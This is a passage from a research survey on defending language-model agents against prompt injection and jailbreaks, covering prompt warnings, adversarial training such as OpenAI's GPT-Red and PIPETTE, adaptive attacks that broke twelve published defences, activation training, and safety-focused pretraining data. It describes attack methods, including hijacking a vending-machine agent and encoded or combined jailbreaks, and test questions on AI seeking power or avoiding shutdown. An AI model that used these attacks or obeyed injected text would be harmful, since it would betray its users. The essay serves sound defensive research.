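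In Anthropic's tests of its 2026 models, reasoning made little difference. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of one of the company's system cards, reports that single attacks on agents operating a computer succeeded against Claude Mythos Preview 0.43% of the time with extended reasoning and 0.39% without it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 12.0% with extended reasoning and 14.4% without it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that with safeguards on, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time with reasoning and 0% without it. Training against injections may have left little for reasoning to improve in Mythos Preview, but that can't fully explain the result for Sonnet 4.6, which still had plenty of room to improve.

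Reasoning can help a great deal when it is hard to work out what somebody is asking for. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes tests in which pieces of a harmful request were scattered through a long text. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss responded safely 27.0% of the time at low reasoning effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. Without the long text around the pieces, it already responded safely 72% of the time at low effort. Wu and colleagues probably found no gain on harmful requests because theirs were direct, so the models had nothing to piece together.

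Comparisons between reasoning models and other models are less informative, because the two groups also differ in training. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested nine reasoning models under pressure over several turns of conversation. Most did significantly better than ordinary assistants, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine.

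### A warning in the instructions

A warning takes much less computation than long reasoning. In *INFUSE*, the benchmark of command-line jobs, Nguyen and colleagues tested a warning on five models, using 20 of their attacks and up to ten jobs on which agents had been especially vulnerable. They put the user's task in brackets and told the agent to follow only the text inside them and ignore any other instructions, including those in files and program output. They also gave the agent a short reminder after every output it read. The average attack success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%.

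Other changes to the text helped less. Labelling outside text as untrusted, with a brief reminder not to obey it, cut the rate to 25.7%. Rewriting outside text in neutral language cut it only to 41.9% and made two of the models slightly easier to attack.

The warning's effect on usefulness varied by model. With it, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed 42.4 percentage points more of its jobs and GPT-4o-mini 8.6 points more, presumably because fewer attacks diverted them. Gemma 3 12B completed 16.9 points fewer, possibly because it started to ignore text that it needed for the job.

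These results probably overstate how well the warning works. Without a defense, attacks succeeded only 19.6% of the time across the whole benchmark, so the warning could prevent far fewer attacks on a typical job. Four of the five models were also tested with the warning on only seven of the ten jobs, so the averages with and without it cover partly different sets of jobs. Most importantly, nobody rewrote the attacks to get around the warning. The attacking model in OpenAI's arithmetic tests did this, for example by arguing that the instruction to ignore its text meant something else.

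Even so, a warning of a few sentences worked about as well against these fixed attacks as specialised training. Nguyen and colleagues compared Meta's injection-trained SecAlign models with the Llama models they came from. The training cut attack success by 55% in the smaller model and 74% in the larger one, while the warning cut it by 75%. The models and tasks differed, so the comparison is rough.

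The warning may have worked by bringing out resistance that the models already had, or by telling them something they couldn't have known. Project files often contain real instructions, such as which package to install first, and users usually want an agent to follow them. Without a warning, the agent has to guess which instructions it is allowed to follow. The warning gives it a rule, and the brackets show which text the rule protects, so the warning helps with the first three of the four conditions. A model that obeys fewer injections after the warning hasn't necessarily become better at detecting manipulation.

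But missing information can't explain every failure. One of the attacks told the agent to upload the user's private key, which a careful employee would refuse to do without a special rule. Dong and colleagues provide better evidence of latent resistance. They warned the model only when a probe detected an injection in its activations, so the information about when to be careful was already in the model, although the advice to be careful still came from outside.

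A more direct test would compare a specific rule with a general reminder to watch out for manipulation, against attackers who can adapt to both. The closest existing result comes from Yang and colleagues, who found that a general instruction to look for mistakes barely helped. The problem was different there, because the bad text was already in the models' reasoning, but the contrast suggests that much of the benefit in *INFUSE* came from the specific rule.

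Developers can't always write such a rule. "Ignore every instruction in a file" suits an agent fixing a bug, but an assistant asked to deal with the day's email has to act on some of the requests in it. The assistant needs to judge which senders may ask for what, and neither the test of a warning in *INFUSE* nor the arithmetic tests measured that ability.

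## Training language models against attacks, and whether it carries over to new ones

If developers can't write rules for which senders may ask for what, they can try to teach a model that judgement through adversarial training, which uses attacks as training examples. In 2022, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, used adversarial training on a classifier meant to reject story passages in which somebody gets hurt. They paid people to find such passages that the classifier missed, then trained it on them. Afterwards, people using a software tool needed 26 minutes to fool the classifier, up from 13. Because human attackers are expensive, developers now also train language models to find attacks.

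### How a round of training works

*GPT-Red*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, describes the largest safety training run with reinforcement learning that any developer has made public. One language model, the attacker, tries to hijack other models, the defenders, and all of them learn as the training goes on. A round works like this:

1. The training program picks a task, such as answering an email, and a defender to attempt it.
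2. It picks a place where an outsider could write, such as the body of an email, and gives the attacker a harmful goal.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads what happened and revises the draft. It then submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that no real outsider could carry out, such as those that change a protected file. The attacker gets no reward for these.
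5. The program inserts a valid attack and lets the defender continue the task.
6. The attacker gets a reward for reaching its goal, and the defender gets one for resisting and finishing the user's work.
7. Reinforcement learning makes each model more likely to repeat what earned it a reward, and the next round begins.

The attacker's search replaces the maximum in the worst-case formula. The attacker targets the current defender, so the training examples change as the defender improves.

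He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, write the defender's reward as a formula. Let *U* be 1 if the agent finishes the user's task and 0 if it doesn't, and let *A* be 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's task and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

$$r = U\,(1-A)$$

An agent gets a reward of 0 if it sends the resignation letter or if it stops work as soon as it reads the suspicious email, because in the second case the user still has no out-of-office reply. Developers can also train the model without a reward. They record what it does with clean material, add an attack to that material, and train it to take the same steps.

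Ordinary refusal training mostly uses harmful requests collected beforehand, which the model should refuse. Refusing is a poor response to a prompt injection, because the user has asked for something harmless. The agent has to ignore the injected instructions in an email or web page and still use the rest.

Developers also train models to rank instructions by their source, an order often called an instruction hierarchy. System rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and text from tools and web pages comes last. This gives the model a general rule for settling conflicts, but an attacker can still write text that appears to come from a higher-ranked source. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss-20b on such a hierarchy. In tests by He and colleagues, an attack search that could make up to 248 attempts per task succeeded against this model on 37 of 40 tasks. After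 they trained the same model on attacks, the search succeeded on four.

### How OpenAI trained its attacker

OpenAI built the attacker, GPT-Red, from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. Training GPT-Red took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI reused tasks from its assistants' training, including web research, email, calendars and programming. In most tasks, the attacker could change one tool result or a few unimportant files. In some, it had to put the attack in an image, and in others it played a user trying to override the developer's instructions or get harmful advice.

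In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack. When OpenAI trained an attacker against nine different defenders, the attacker learned to look for each one's weaknesses, and its attacks on one defender didn't always work on the others.

When attacking GPT-5.1 in scenarios from the Gray Swan competition, GPT-Red succeeded more often than the human participants had. OpenAI also had it attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

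### What the results for GPT-5.6 show

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in the reinforcement learning stage of GPT-5.6. It trained the model on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back one dataset from each area of work and excluded programming tasks from this training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best one. Because the tests contain errors, even a perfect model could not always score 100%.

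These attacks were new to GPT-5.6, but the same attacker had produced them, so they may have relied on familiar tricks. Attacks written by people are a better check. GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack in the Gray Swan dataset, and the one apparent success was a grading error. However, people wrote those attacks against models from 2025 and didn't revise them for GPT-5.6. In a harder test, GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the competition's scenarios and could try them on GPT-5.6 while writing them. Fewer than 4% of these attacks succeeded.

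The largest reported change was in resistance to attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, which rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.1 had already received substantial robustness training, including on the instruction hierarchy, but not against a strong automated attacker. The test attacks came from an attacker that specialised in this kind of attack, which probably explains why GPT-5.1 did so badly.

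OpenAI had been training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's weaker predecessors since GPT-5.2. GPT-Red attacked each model from GPT-5.3 onwards in the competition's scenarios, and its success rate fell with each new version. We would expect this if the training worked, but the versions also differed in capability and in the rest of their training. The comparison may also favour GPT-5.6, because GPT-Red had been trained against models up to GPT-5.5 and may have been better at exploiting their weaknesses.

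A separate experiment gives better evidence about cause. OpenAI trained a smaller GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: a fixed one, a fixed one that could test and revise its drafts, and one that learned along with the defender. The defender's resistance to attacks outside its training rose fairly steadily, and rose fastest and furthest when it trained against the attacker that kept learning. But these attacks came through the chat, from a user trying to override higher-ranking instructions, so the result may not carry over fully to agents that read email. OpenAI would have to train GPT-5.6 both with and without GPT-Red's attacks to measure how much they helped, and *GPT-Red* includes no such comparison.

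It is also unclear whether this training makes models less useful. OpenAI says it tested for excessive refusal, but the paper reports no results for it and no capability scores. When He et al. trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate its own earlier behaviour in the presence of attacks, the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 40% to as low as 15%.

GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, long conversations and images than on written injections. That may be one reason GPT-5.6 Sol, which rarely obeyed injected instructions, did much worse in OpenAI's later jailbreak tests for cyberattacks.

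### Why safety training may not reach as far as capability

The tests of GPT-5.6 on attacks outside its training matter because there is a good argument for expecting such tests to go badly. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, call the problem mismatched generalisation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does.
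2. So a model has many abilities that no safety training example ever used.
3. The ability to follow instructions carries over to these areas more readily than the habit of refusing does.
4. So an attacker can get a harmful request answered by putting it in a form that the model understands but its safety training never covered.

If this is right, greater capability can make a model easier to attack, because the model might not refuse harmful requests that rely on its new abilities. Wei and colleagues found an example of this when they wrote requests in a common text encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't read them, so it gave a harmful answer 3% of the time. GPT-4 could read them and gave a harmful answer 34% of the time.

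They also found a case where training had worked against the attack it targeted but not against others. Claude v1.3 had apparently learned to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack in the study failed against it. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests in their main set, at least one of the other attacks succeeded. Combinations of simple attacks worked particularly well. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies the same idea to newer safety training, and proposes that attacks which fail separately can succeed together because the combination is less like anything in the training data.

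The argument depends mostly on its third premise, that refusal generalises less well than other abilities. This is an observation about particular models, and it won't necessarily always hold. A more capable model might recognise that an encoded request means the same as the plain version and refuse it for the same reason. In the experiments by Howe and colleagues, larger classifiers applied what they had learned from attacks slightly more broadly than smaller ones did.

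Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter can't flag a harmful request written in an encoding it can't decode. One way to meet this requirement is to build the attacker from the developer's best model, as OpenAI did. That attacker has nearly all the defender's abilities, so it can at least look for weaknesses in the newest abilities.

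### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Many published defences looked nearly perfect because researchers tested them on a fixed set of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 of them with attackers that could adapt. Depending on the defence, they used reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote promising attacks, or the model's gradients. They also ran a competition with more than 500 people. The table shows how often the automated attacks succeeded.

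| Defence | Type | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Instructions and reminders | Over 95% |
| RPO | Optimised instructions | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on attacks | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate filter | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate filter | 71% |
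| MELON | Second run to expose injections | 95% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test of the input | Bypassed in every case |

The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. SecAlign's was 2% on a fixed set of injections. When Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching against fixed attacks, as few as 1% succeeded. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material, so together they resemble the warning in *INFUSE*. These results suggest an adaptive attacker would make that warning much less effective.

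The attackers had a large amount of computation because the researchers wanted to know whether each defence could fail. The results refute the claim that these defences stop a determined attacker, but they show little about how much extra work each one creates for attackers. That work matters because a defence that attackers can break in a day may still be useful against people who won't spend a day on it.

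The three training methods in the table may have failed because their developers prepared attacks in advance, using rules of thumb and some optimisation, and then trained on them. Nasr and colleagues compare this with early work on image classifiers, where the same approach also failed. Computing new attacks against the current model throughout training did make classifiers more resistant, but only to the kinds of attack used in training. GPT-Red's training applies the same principle to language models.

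However, developers had already used a similar approach for Data Sentinel, one of the 12 defences. They trained its detector against an opponent that tried to get past it, but the new attacks still bypassed it every time. So training against an attacker isn't enough if the attacker explores too little. People were also better than the automated search at finding weaknesses. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants as a group broke all of them.

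### Learning a list or learning a rule

Suppose a developer trains an agent on a thousand emails in which strangers pose as the user's boss. The agent might learn only to ignore similar emails, or it might learn that an email can't change what the user asked for. Either agent would pass a test on more emails of the same kind, but only the second would also ignore a forged calendar entry or an instruction hidden in a photo.

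To tell the two apart, the developer would have to leave a whole kind of attack out of training and then let an attacker adapt to the trained model using that kind. Let *W*₀ be the work an attacker needs to break the original model with attacks of kind B. Let *W*_B be the work needed after training on B, and *W*_A the work needed after training only on a different kind, A. One way to measure transfer is

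$$T=\frac{\log(W_A/W_0)}{\log(W_B/W_0)}$$

If *T* is 0, training on A gave no protection against B, as we would expect if the model had learned a list. If *T* is 1, training on A protected the model against B as well as training on B itself, which would be good evidence that the model had learned a rule covering both. Suppose B originally takes ten attempts to succeed, and training on B raises this to 1,000. If training on A raises it to 100, *T* is one half.

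A high *T* wouldn't be enough by itself, because an agent could reach it by ignoring every instruction in every email. The developer also has to test emails whose requests the user wants the agent to carry out. The evidence would be more convincing if *T* rose as the developer added more kinds of attack to the training, since that would suggest the model was replacing many separate exceptions with something more general.

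The table shows how many steps gradient-guided token swaps needed on average in the text-scoring experiments by Tamber and colleagues, and the rough value of *T* that follows. Crude edits are changes such as misspellings and repeated words.

| Model | Trained on | Average steps | *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | No attacks | 62 | |
| Reranker | Token swaps | 178 | 1 |
| Reranker | Crude edits | 106 | 0.5 |
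| Reranker | Inserted text | 52 | −0.2 |
| Reward model | No attacks | 94 | |
| Reward model | Token swaps | 258 | 1 |
| Reward model | Crude edits | 176 | 0.6 |
| Reward model | Inserted text | 142 | 0.4 |

The values are approximate because the search stopped after 512 steps. Still, the pattern makes sense. Crude edits and token swaps both alter words that are already there, and training on crude edits gave about half the benefit of training on the swaps. Inserted text is a different kind of attack. Training on it helped the reward model somewhat but made the reranker slightly easier to attack with swaps. These models seem to have learned rules of limited breadth, and how far the rules reached depended on the model as well as the attacks. (Both models give a text a score and don't reason about it first, so they can't show how far an assistant would generalise.)

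Stronger training against one kind of attack also didn't always improve resistance to another. Rerankers trained more strongly on crude edits were less resistant to inserted sentences. Training a model to give similar scores to paraphrases had weak and inconsistent effects.

The combined training had a practical benefit, though. In 2023, Gleave and colleagues worried that a model trained for a helper's approval would learn to exploit the helper's errors. A reward model is one such helper, so Tamber and colleagues used their attack-trained reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B and compared the resulting assistant with one trained using an ordinary reward model. With a moderate limit on how far the assistants could drift from the original Llama, a language model acting as judge preferred the assistant trained with the attack-trained reward model 46% of the time and the other 40%, with the rest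 ties. The preferred assistant had also drifted less, which is consistent with it having exploited fewer errors in its reward model.

### Finding more varied attacks

If narrow training gives narrow resistance, a developer needs an attacker that finds many kinds of weakness. An attacker optimized only for success rate may find one trick that works and use it everywhere. He and colleagues tested this by collecting training data from two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, and from their own, PIPETTE-Red. They trained separate copies of two models on each collection, then measured the highest success rate among three unfamiliar attacks, two of them adaptive, on 40 tasks from AgentDojo.

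| Model | Attacker used in training | Training tasks it broke | Attack success after reinforcement learning | Attack success after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33% | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 69% | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE-Red | 71% | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RL-Hammer | 25% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISmith | 27% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
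| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE-Red | 41% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith succeeded against Qwen on twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer and collected many more attacks, but reinforcement learning on those attacks produced a much less robust model than reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's. The training of both older attackers encouraged some variety in wording, but rephrasing the same trick was enough to meet that goal.

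PIPETTE-Red gets an extra reward for new tricks. A language model describes how each successful attack diverts the agent, and an algorithm breaks these descriptions down into a small set of basic strategies. A score *E* between 0 and 1 then measures how well the known strategies explain a new attack. If *S* is 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one, the extra reward is

$$r_{\text{new}} = S\,(1-E)$$

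A reworded version of an old trick has an *E* close to 1 and earns almost no extra reward. The program adds each new strategy the attacker finds to the set, so the attacker has to keep looking for others. By the end, the strategies PIPETTE-Red had found for Qwen explained a set of unfamiliar attacks with an average score of about 0.60, compared with about 0.20 for RL-Hammer's strategies.

This is good evidence that variety matters, but other differences may have contributed. PIPETTE-Red also collected the most attacks, and the three attackers sampled tasks differently. Nobody has checked the automatic novelty scores against human judgement.

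In the full method, He and colleagues also trained the defender to check in its reasoning, before each action, whether the latest material contains an attempt to redirect the task and whether every planned action serves something the user asked for. The second check is close to the general rule a developer would want an agent to learn. A further reward for individual tokens favours those that become more likely when the model is told to ignore the attack, and penalises those that become more likely when it is told to obey.

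Rewarding only the right outcome cut the success rate of one unfamiliar attack on Qwen3-4B from 46.2% to 3.6%. Adding the checks improved usefulness more than resistance, lowering the attack's success rate only to 2.4% but raising the share of users' tasks completed under attack from 45% to 57%. With the token rewards as well, the model completed 65% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before any training on attacks.

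The next table compares models trained with the full method to the same models before that training, and to models trained with earlier methods where He and colleagues had one to test. The rates are for the more successful of their two adaptive searches.

| Model | Before training | Earlier training method | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
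| gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | | 10.0% |

All the training tasks came from a different benchmark than the test tasks, so some of the resistance carried over to new tasks and attacks. But both benchmarks include tools for email, calendars, banking and files, which makes that transfer easier.

The SecAlign results are a reason for caution about PIPETTE's low attack success rates. The search succeeded on 12.5% of tasks against SecAlign here, while Nasr and colleagues reached 96% on AgentDojo with the same type of search. The two teams may have tested different sizes of SecAlign, and the search here succeeded on only 17.5% of tasks even against the undefended Llama. But He and colleagues used a small, four-billion-parameter model to write the attacks, and they acknowledge that a larger budget might succeed more often. PIPETTE shows a clear improvement against a modest attacker, but results against a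 much stronger one could be quite different.

PIPETTE also attacked the original model once and trained on the results, but did not attack the improved model and train again, so it would have missed any weakness the training created. In the Go experiments, each round revealed new versions of the trick, so further rounds would be a useful test of how general PIPETTE's defence is.

### Training for the same internal activity

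Another way to teach a rule is to train a model so that the attack makes no difference to what happens inside it. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, start with pairs of prompts. One is clean, and the other contains an injection or disguises the same harmful request as something innocent. The two prompts end with the same few formatting tokens, usually about six, just before the model begins to reason. Training pushes the activations at those tokens towards the values they have in the original model when it reads the clean prompt:

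$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\|h_{\theta}(\text{attacked})_{\ell,t}-h_{0}(\text{clean})_{\ell,t}\big\|^{2}$$

Here *h* stands for the activations, *ℓ* for the layer and *t* for the token. The subscript *θ* marks the model in training and 0 marks the original. A similar penalty on harmless prompts keeps the model's ordinary behaviour from changing much. The method needs no example answers.

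Shah and colleagues compared matching activations with training a model to write the same reasoning and answer for both prompts. They tested five open reasoning models and trained a new attacker by reinforcement learning against each defended version. This kind of attacker succeeded nearly every time against undefended models. On gpt-oss-20b, one set of fixed injections succeeded 4.4% of the time against the model trained to match written output and 29.6% of the time against the one trained to match activations. The order reversed with the adaptive attacker, which succeeded 57.4% of the time against output matching and 37.0% of the time against activation matching.

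Matching activations was the better defence against adaptive injections on four of the five models. On Phi-4-reasoning, matching the output worked better but damaged performance on ordinary tasks. Neither method worked well on Gemma 4 E4B. Results for jailbreaks were stronger: training on only about 100 pairs reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks to near zero on three models. None of these tests involved agents that use tools, and the injections had to make the model begin its answer with a particular word, which is much simpler than getting an agent to send a letter.

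The resistance to jailbreaks also seems to take effect before the model reasons. Shah and colleagues replaced the defended models' reasoning with reasoning in which the undefended version had already decided to comply. Models trained to match activations still tended to refuse, while models trained to match output often went on to give a harmful answer.

For jailbreaks, this training adds very little new information about what is harmful. It teaches the model to respond internally to a disguised request as it already does to the plain version, which it would usually refuse. This fits the claim that resistance is latent in the model quite well, since much of the necessary judgement was there before the training on attacks.

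A steering experiment supports the same reading. The researchers averaged the change that training on attacks had made to Qwen3-8B's activations and added it to the undefended model. At moderate strength, the model began to refuse disguised harmful requests while still answering nearly all harmless ones. At the highest strength, it refused most of the disguised requests but also about 21% of the harmless ones. So the undefended model could already distinguish many of the disguised requests from harmless ones, though the researchers needed training on attacks to find the change that made it refuse them. The undefended model was a finished assistant with its own safety training, so the experiment can't show how much of that ability came from pretraining.

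## Building resistance into the pretraining data

Researchers can isolate what pretraining contributes by training several models from scratch on different text and giving them all the same post-training. The models are small because pretraining is expensive, but the experiments can show whether developers can build resistance into a model by choosing its pretraining text.

Developers can filter out harmful documents, or keep them and label them as harmful. They can also add documents that show an AI behaving well, or documents that show an attack and the right response to it. For the agent that found the forged email, filtering would remove phishing emails from its pretraining text, and labelling would mark them as phishing. A document showing good behaviour might be a story about an assistant that checks an odd request with its user. The attack documents would show forged emails and agents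 that ignore them.

Researchers in this area often measure how models answer ordinary questions. Better answers are not evidence of robustness, because nobody chose the questions to make the model fail.

### Labelling, filtering and rewriting harmful text

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of using human preferences to pretrain models of roughly 100 million parameters. The best was conditional training, in which a reward model scores the training text and the language model learns to predict each piece of text given its score. The model therefore learns *P*(text | score) instead of the usual *P*(text), which lets a developer later ask for text that scores well.

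Conditional training worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on feedback, and it didn't make the models worse at other tasks. It cut the rate of unwanted text by up to a factor of ten, both with no prompt and with adversarial prompts found over repeated rounds of attack. This is evidence of robustness, but models this small could only continue text, so there was no user's task for an attacker to hijack.

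In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues combined several methods in models with 1.7 billion parameters. They rated web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 and had a language model rewrite the moderately harmful ones to add context. For example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They turned the most harmful documents into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and then into articles that teach the same moral points.

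They also inserted a warning tag at random positions in harmful text. When the model later writes an answer, a search procedure considers several possible continuations at each step and drops the half that the model predicts are most likely to lead to the tag.

Before any post-training, the ordinary model completed 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained model 11%. After post-training that included examples of refusal, both almost always refused such prompts. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on school maths problems, which are harmless, though training on them can still weaken refusals. The table shows how often models with different pretraining data complied with harmful requests after the maths training.

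| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen harmful text can't learn how to respond to it. The tags also had to be in the pretraining data. When the researchers added them only during fine-tuning, the model complied with about 30% of requests after the maths training.

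Maini and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but the requests came from fixed public test sets, not from a search for inputs that would defeat each model. The results are good evidence that pretraining data can make refusals last longer during further training, but weak evidence about how well the models resist attackers who choose their inputs.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, tested when to add the rewritten text, refusals and tags. Models saw only safe text until the additions began, which was at the start of pretraining, after 20% or 60% of it, or never. On fixed harmful requests, the base model that never got the additions was the least safe, and adding them after 20% or 60% often worked best.

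The researchers then ran GCG, the gradient-guided search for strings, against each model separately. When the models wrote their answers in the usual way, the timing of the additions made no noticeable difference to how often the attack succeeded. Timing mattered only with the tag-based search, where the models that got the additions after 20% or 60% of pretraining were much more robust than the other two. (The experiment included no model pretrained on ordinary web text, and models that got the additions earlier also saw more of them, so it can't separate timing from quantity.)

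Linear probes separated harmful from safe text best in the models trained with tags from the start. This resembles what Dong and colleagues found for injections. The models contained information about harm, but it did little to protect them from the search until a separate procedure used it.

### Examples of an AI that behaves well

Marks and colleagues recommended adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They studied what they call the alignment prior, the probability distribution over a base model's possible behaviours when it acts as a particular persona, such as an AI assistant. Some of these behaviours are aligned with what people want from it and some are not.

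To measure it, they wrote 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer two actions. The bad action would help an AI pursue many different goals, for example by giving it more power or preventing its shutdown. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make the new model loyal either to the developers' specification or to the current AI's values.

For each of 2,671 questions, language models wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, about AI systems in similar situations. The AI chooses well in one set of documents and badly in the other. The remaining 1,503 questions had no documents written for them, so the researchers could check whether any effect carried over.

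Each model was trained on about 550 billion tokens of text. The invented documents made up about 1% of that text for the two models trained on them. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
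| Ordinary text, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Filtering out discussion of AI helped in Tice and colleagues' experiment, though filtering out harmful text in general had made the model in Maini and colleagues' *Safety Pretraining* worse. Adding good examples worked much better than filtering in both experiments.

The difference survived post-training. The researchers fine-tuned every model on the same set of about two million conversations, then trained it on preferences between answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with examples of good behaviour. Surprisingly, the model pretrained with text about AI behaving badly also did better after post-training than the model pretrained on ordinary text. One possible reason is that bad behaviour is easier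 to train out of a model that has already learned clearly what it is.

The good examples still worked when they were added only in the last 1% of base-model training. The rate after post-training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they were added throughout, and the late addition used about a tenth as many tokens of invented text. A developer could therefore try this on an existing base model. Average scores on tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

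Tice and colleagues report that alignment priors also persist through further training of the finished model on harmless material. In an early version of the experiment, training on multiple-choice and coding questions largely undid the benefit of post-training for the model pretrained on ordinary text, while a model pretrained with good examples kept its low rate. However, good examples did not prevent the wider misbehaviour that can follow from narrow training, as with the model that learned to write insecure code.

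The effect may be fairly narrow. The researchers also tried fiction, including public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion, but it worked much less well than documents about situations like those in the test. They suggest that too much of the text in stories is plot and scenery, or that the models were too small to apply a lesson from a gentle story to a high-stakes decision.

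Nobody attacked the models in any of these tests. A model could also score perfectly on all 4,174 questions and still send the resignation letter, because the questions concern an AI that might choose to deceive people or seize power, whereas the agent that sends the letter has mistaken a stranger's instruction for its user's.

If we treat the rates of 45% and 9% as the weights of a badly behaved persona, the attacker in the earlier Bayesian example would need only about three more sentences to make up the difference. The good examples might also weaken the effect of each sentence, but we would have to attack the model to measure that.

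### Whether the added documents could teach distrust

The essay *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that this kind of data could do harm in more capable models. Its author calls the argument speculative. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Language models invented the added documents, and nothing else in the training text refers to them.
2. A capable model could recognise that they are fabricated.
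3. It could infer that its developers had given it a false picture of the world because they didn't trust it.
4. Human stories contain a character who fits this situation well: the child who discovers that its parents lied, resents them and rebels.
5. If a good character learned in pretraining persists through post-training, a resentful one would too.

In a reply under the essay, a member of the *Alignment Pretraining* team pointed out that there is no empirical evidence for this. They argued that a model given no good examples early on is more likely to resent its later training than a model given them is to resent its early training. Developers also don't have to deceive the model, since they can say openly that the stories are synthetic and what they are for. A 2025 study by Slocum and colleagues found that the reliability of a document's source made little or no difference to how well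 models absorbed its contents.

The essay's author agreed that the evidence was weak but noted that the same study had found that implanted beliefs were brittle when they contradicted basic knowledge of the world. The study also used about 20 million tokens of invented text, while Tice and colleagues generated about 11 billion. Another reader doubted the second and third steps, because a model would have to understand its own situation while still in pretraining, or recall the documents in detail afterwards. Even then, developers use synthetic text for many purposes, so the model would have little reason to single out these documents.

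Labelling the documents honestly seems an easy precaution, and it removes most of the third step. The objection still matters for robustness, because a model that distrusted its developers might be easier to turn against them. An attacker could claim to reveal what the developers had hidden, and such a model would be more likely to believe it. Developers could test this by pretraining one model on labelled documents and another on unlabelled ones, then attacking both with such claims.

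### Writing the assistant's character into web text

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to put the assistant into the pretraining text, and they attacked the resulting models. They started with 500 billion tokens of ordinary text and selected every document that a classifier rated as harmful, plus an equal amount of harmless text, which together made up about a tenth of the documents. A language model with a 35-article constitution then added a short first-person comment to each selected document about what was right or wrong in the text up to that point.

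A special token introduces every comment, and the same token later introduces the assistant's replies. This is meant to make post-training attach the assistant to a character already learned in pretraining, a process called persona binding. The comments average 53 tokens and make up about 0.55% of the training text.

The researchers pretrained five versions of a model with three billion parameters. Two were trained on data without the comments, and the data for one of these also had the harmful documents removed. The other three had the comments in their data throughout pretraining, in a final stage, or in both. The researchers then post-trained all five on the same 300,000 conversations, a tenth of which were about safety.

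The jailbreak tests included fixed requests, role-play templates and two adaptive attacks. In one, another language model revised its request up to 12 times for each harmful goal. The other used gradients to search for a string that worked against the particular model being tested. In most tests, an attack counted as successful if any of five answers was harmful.

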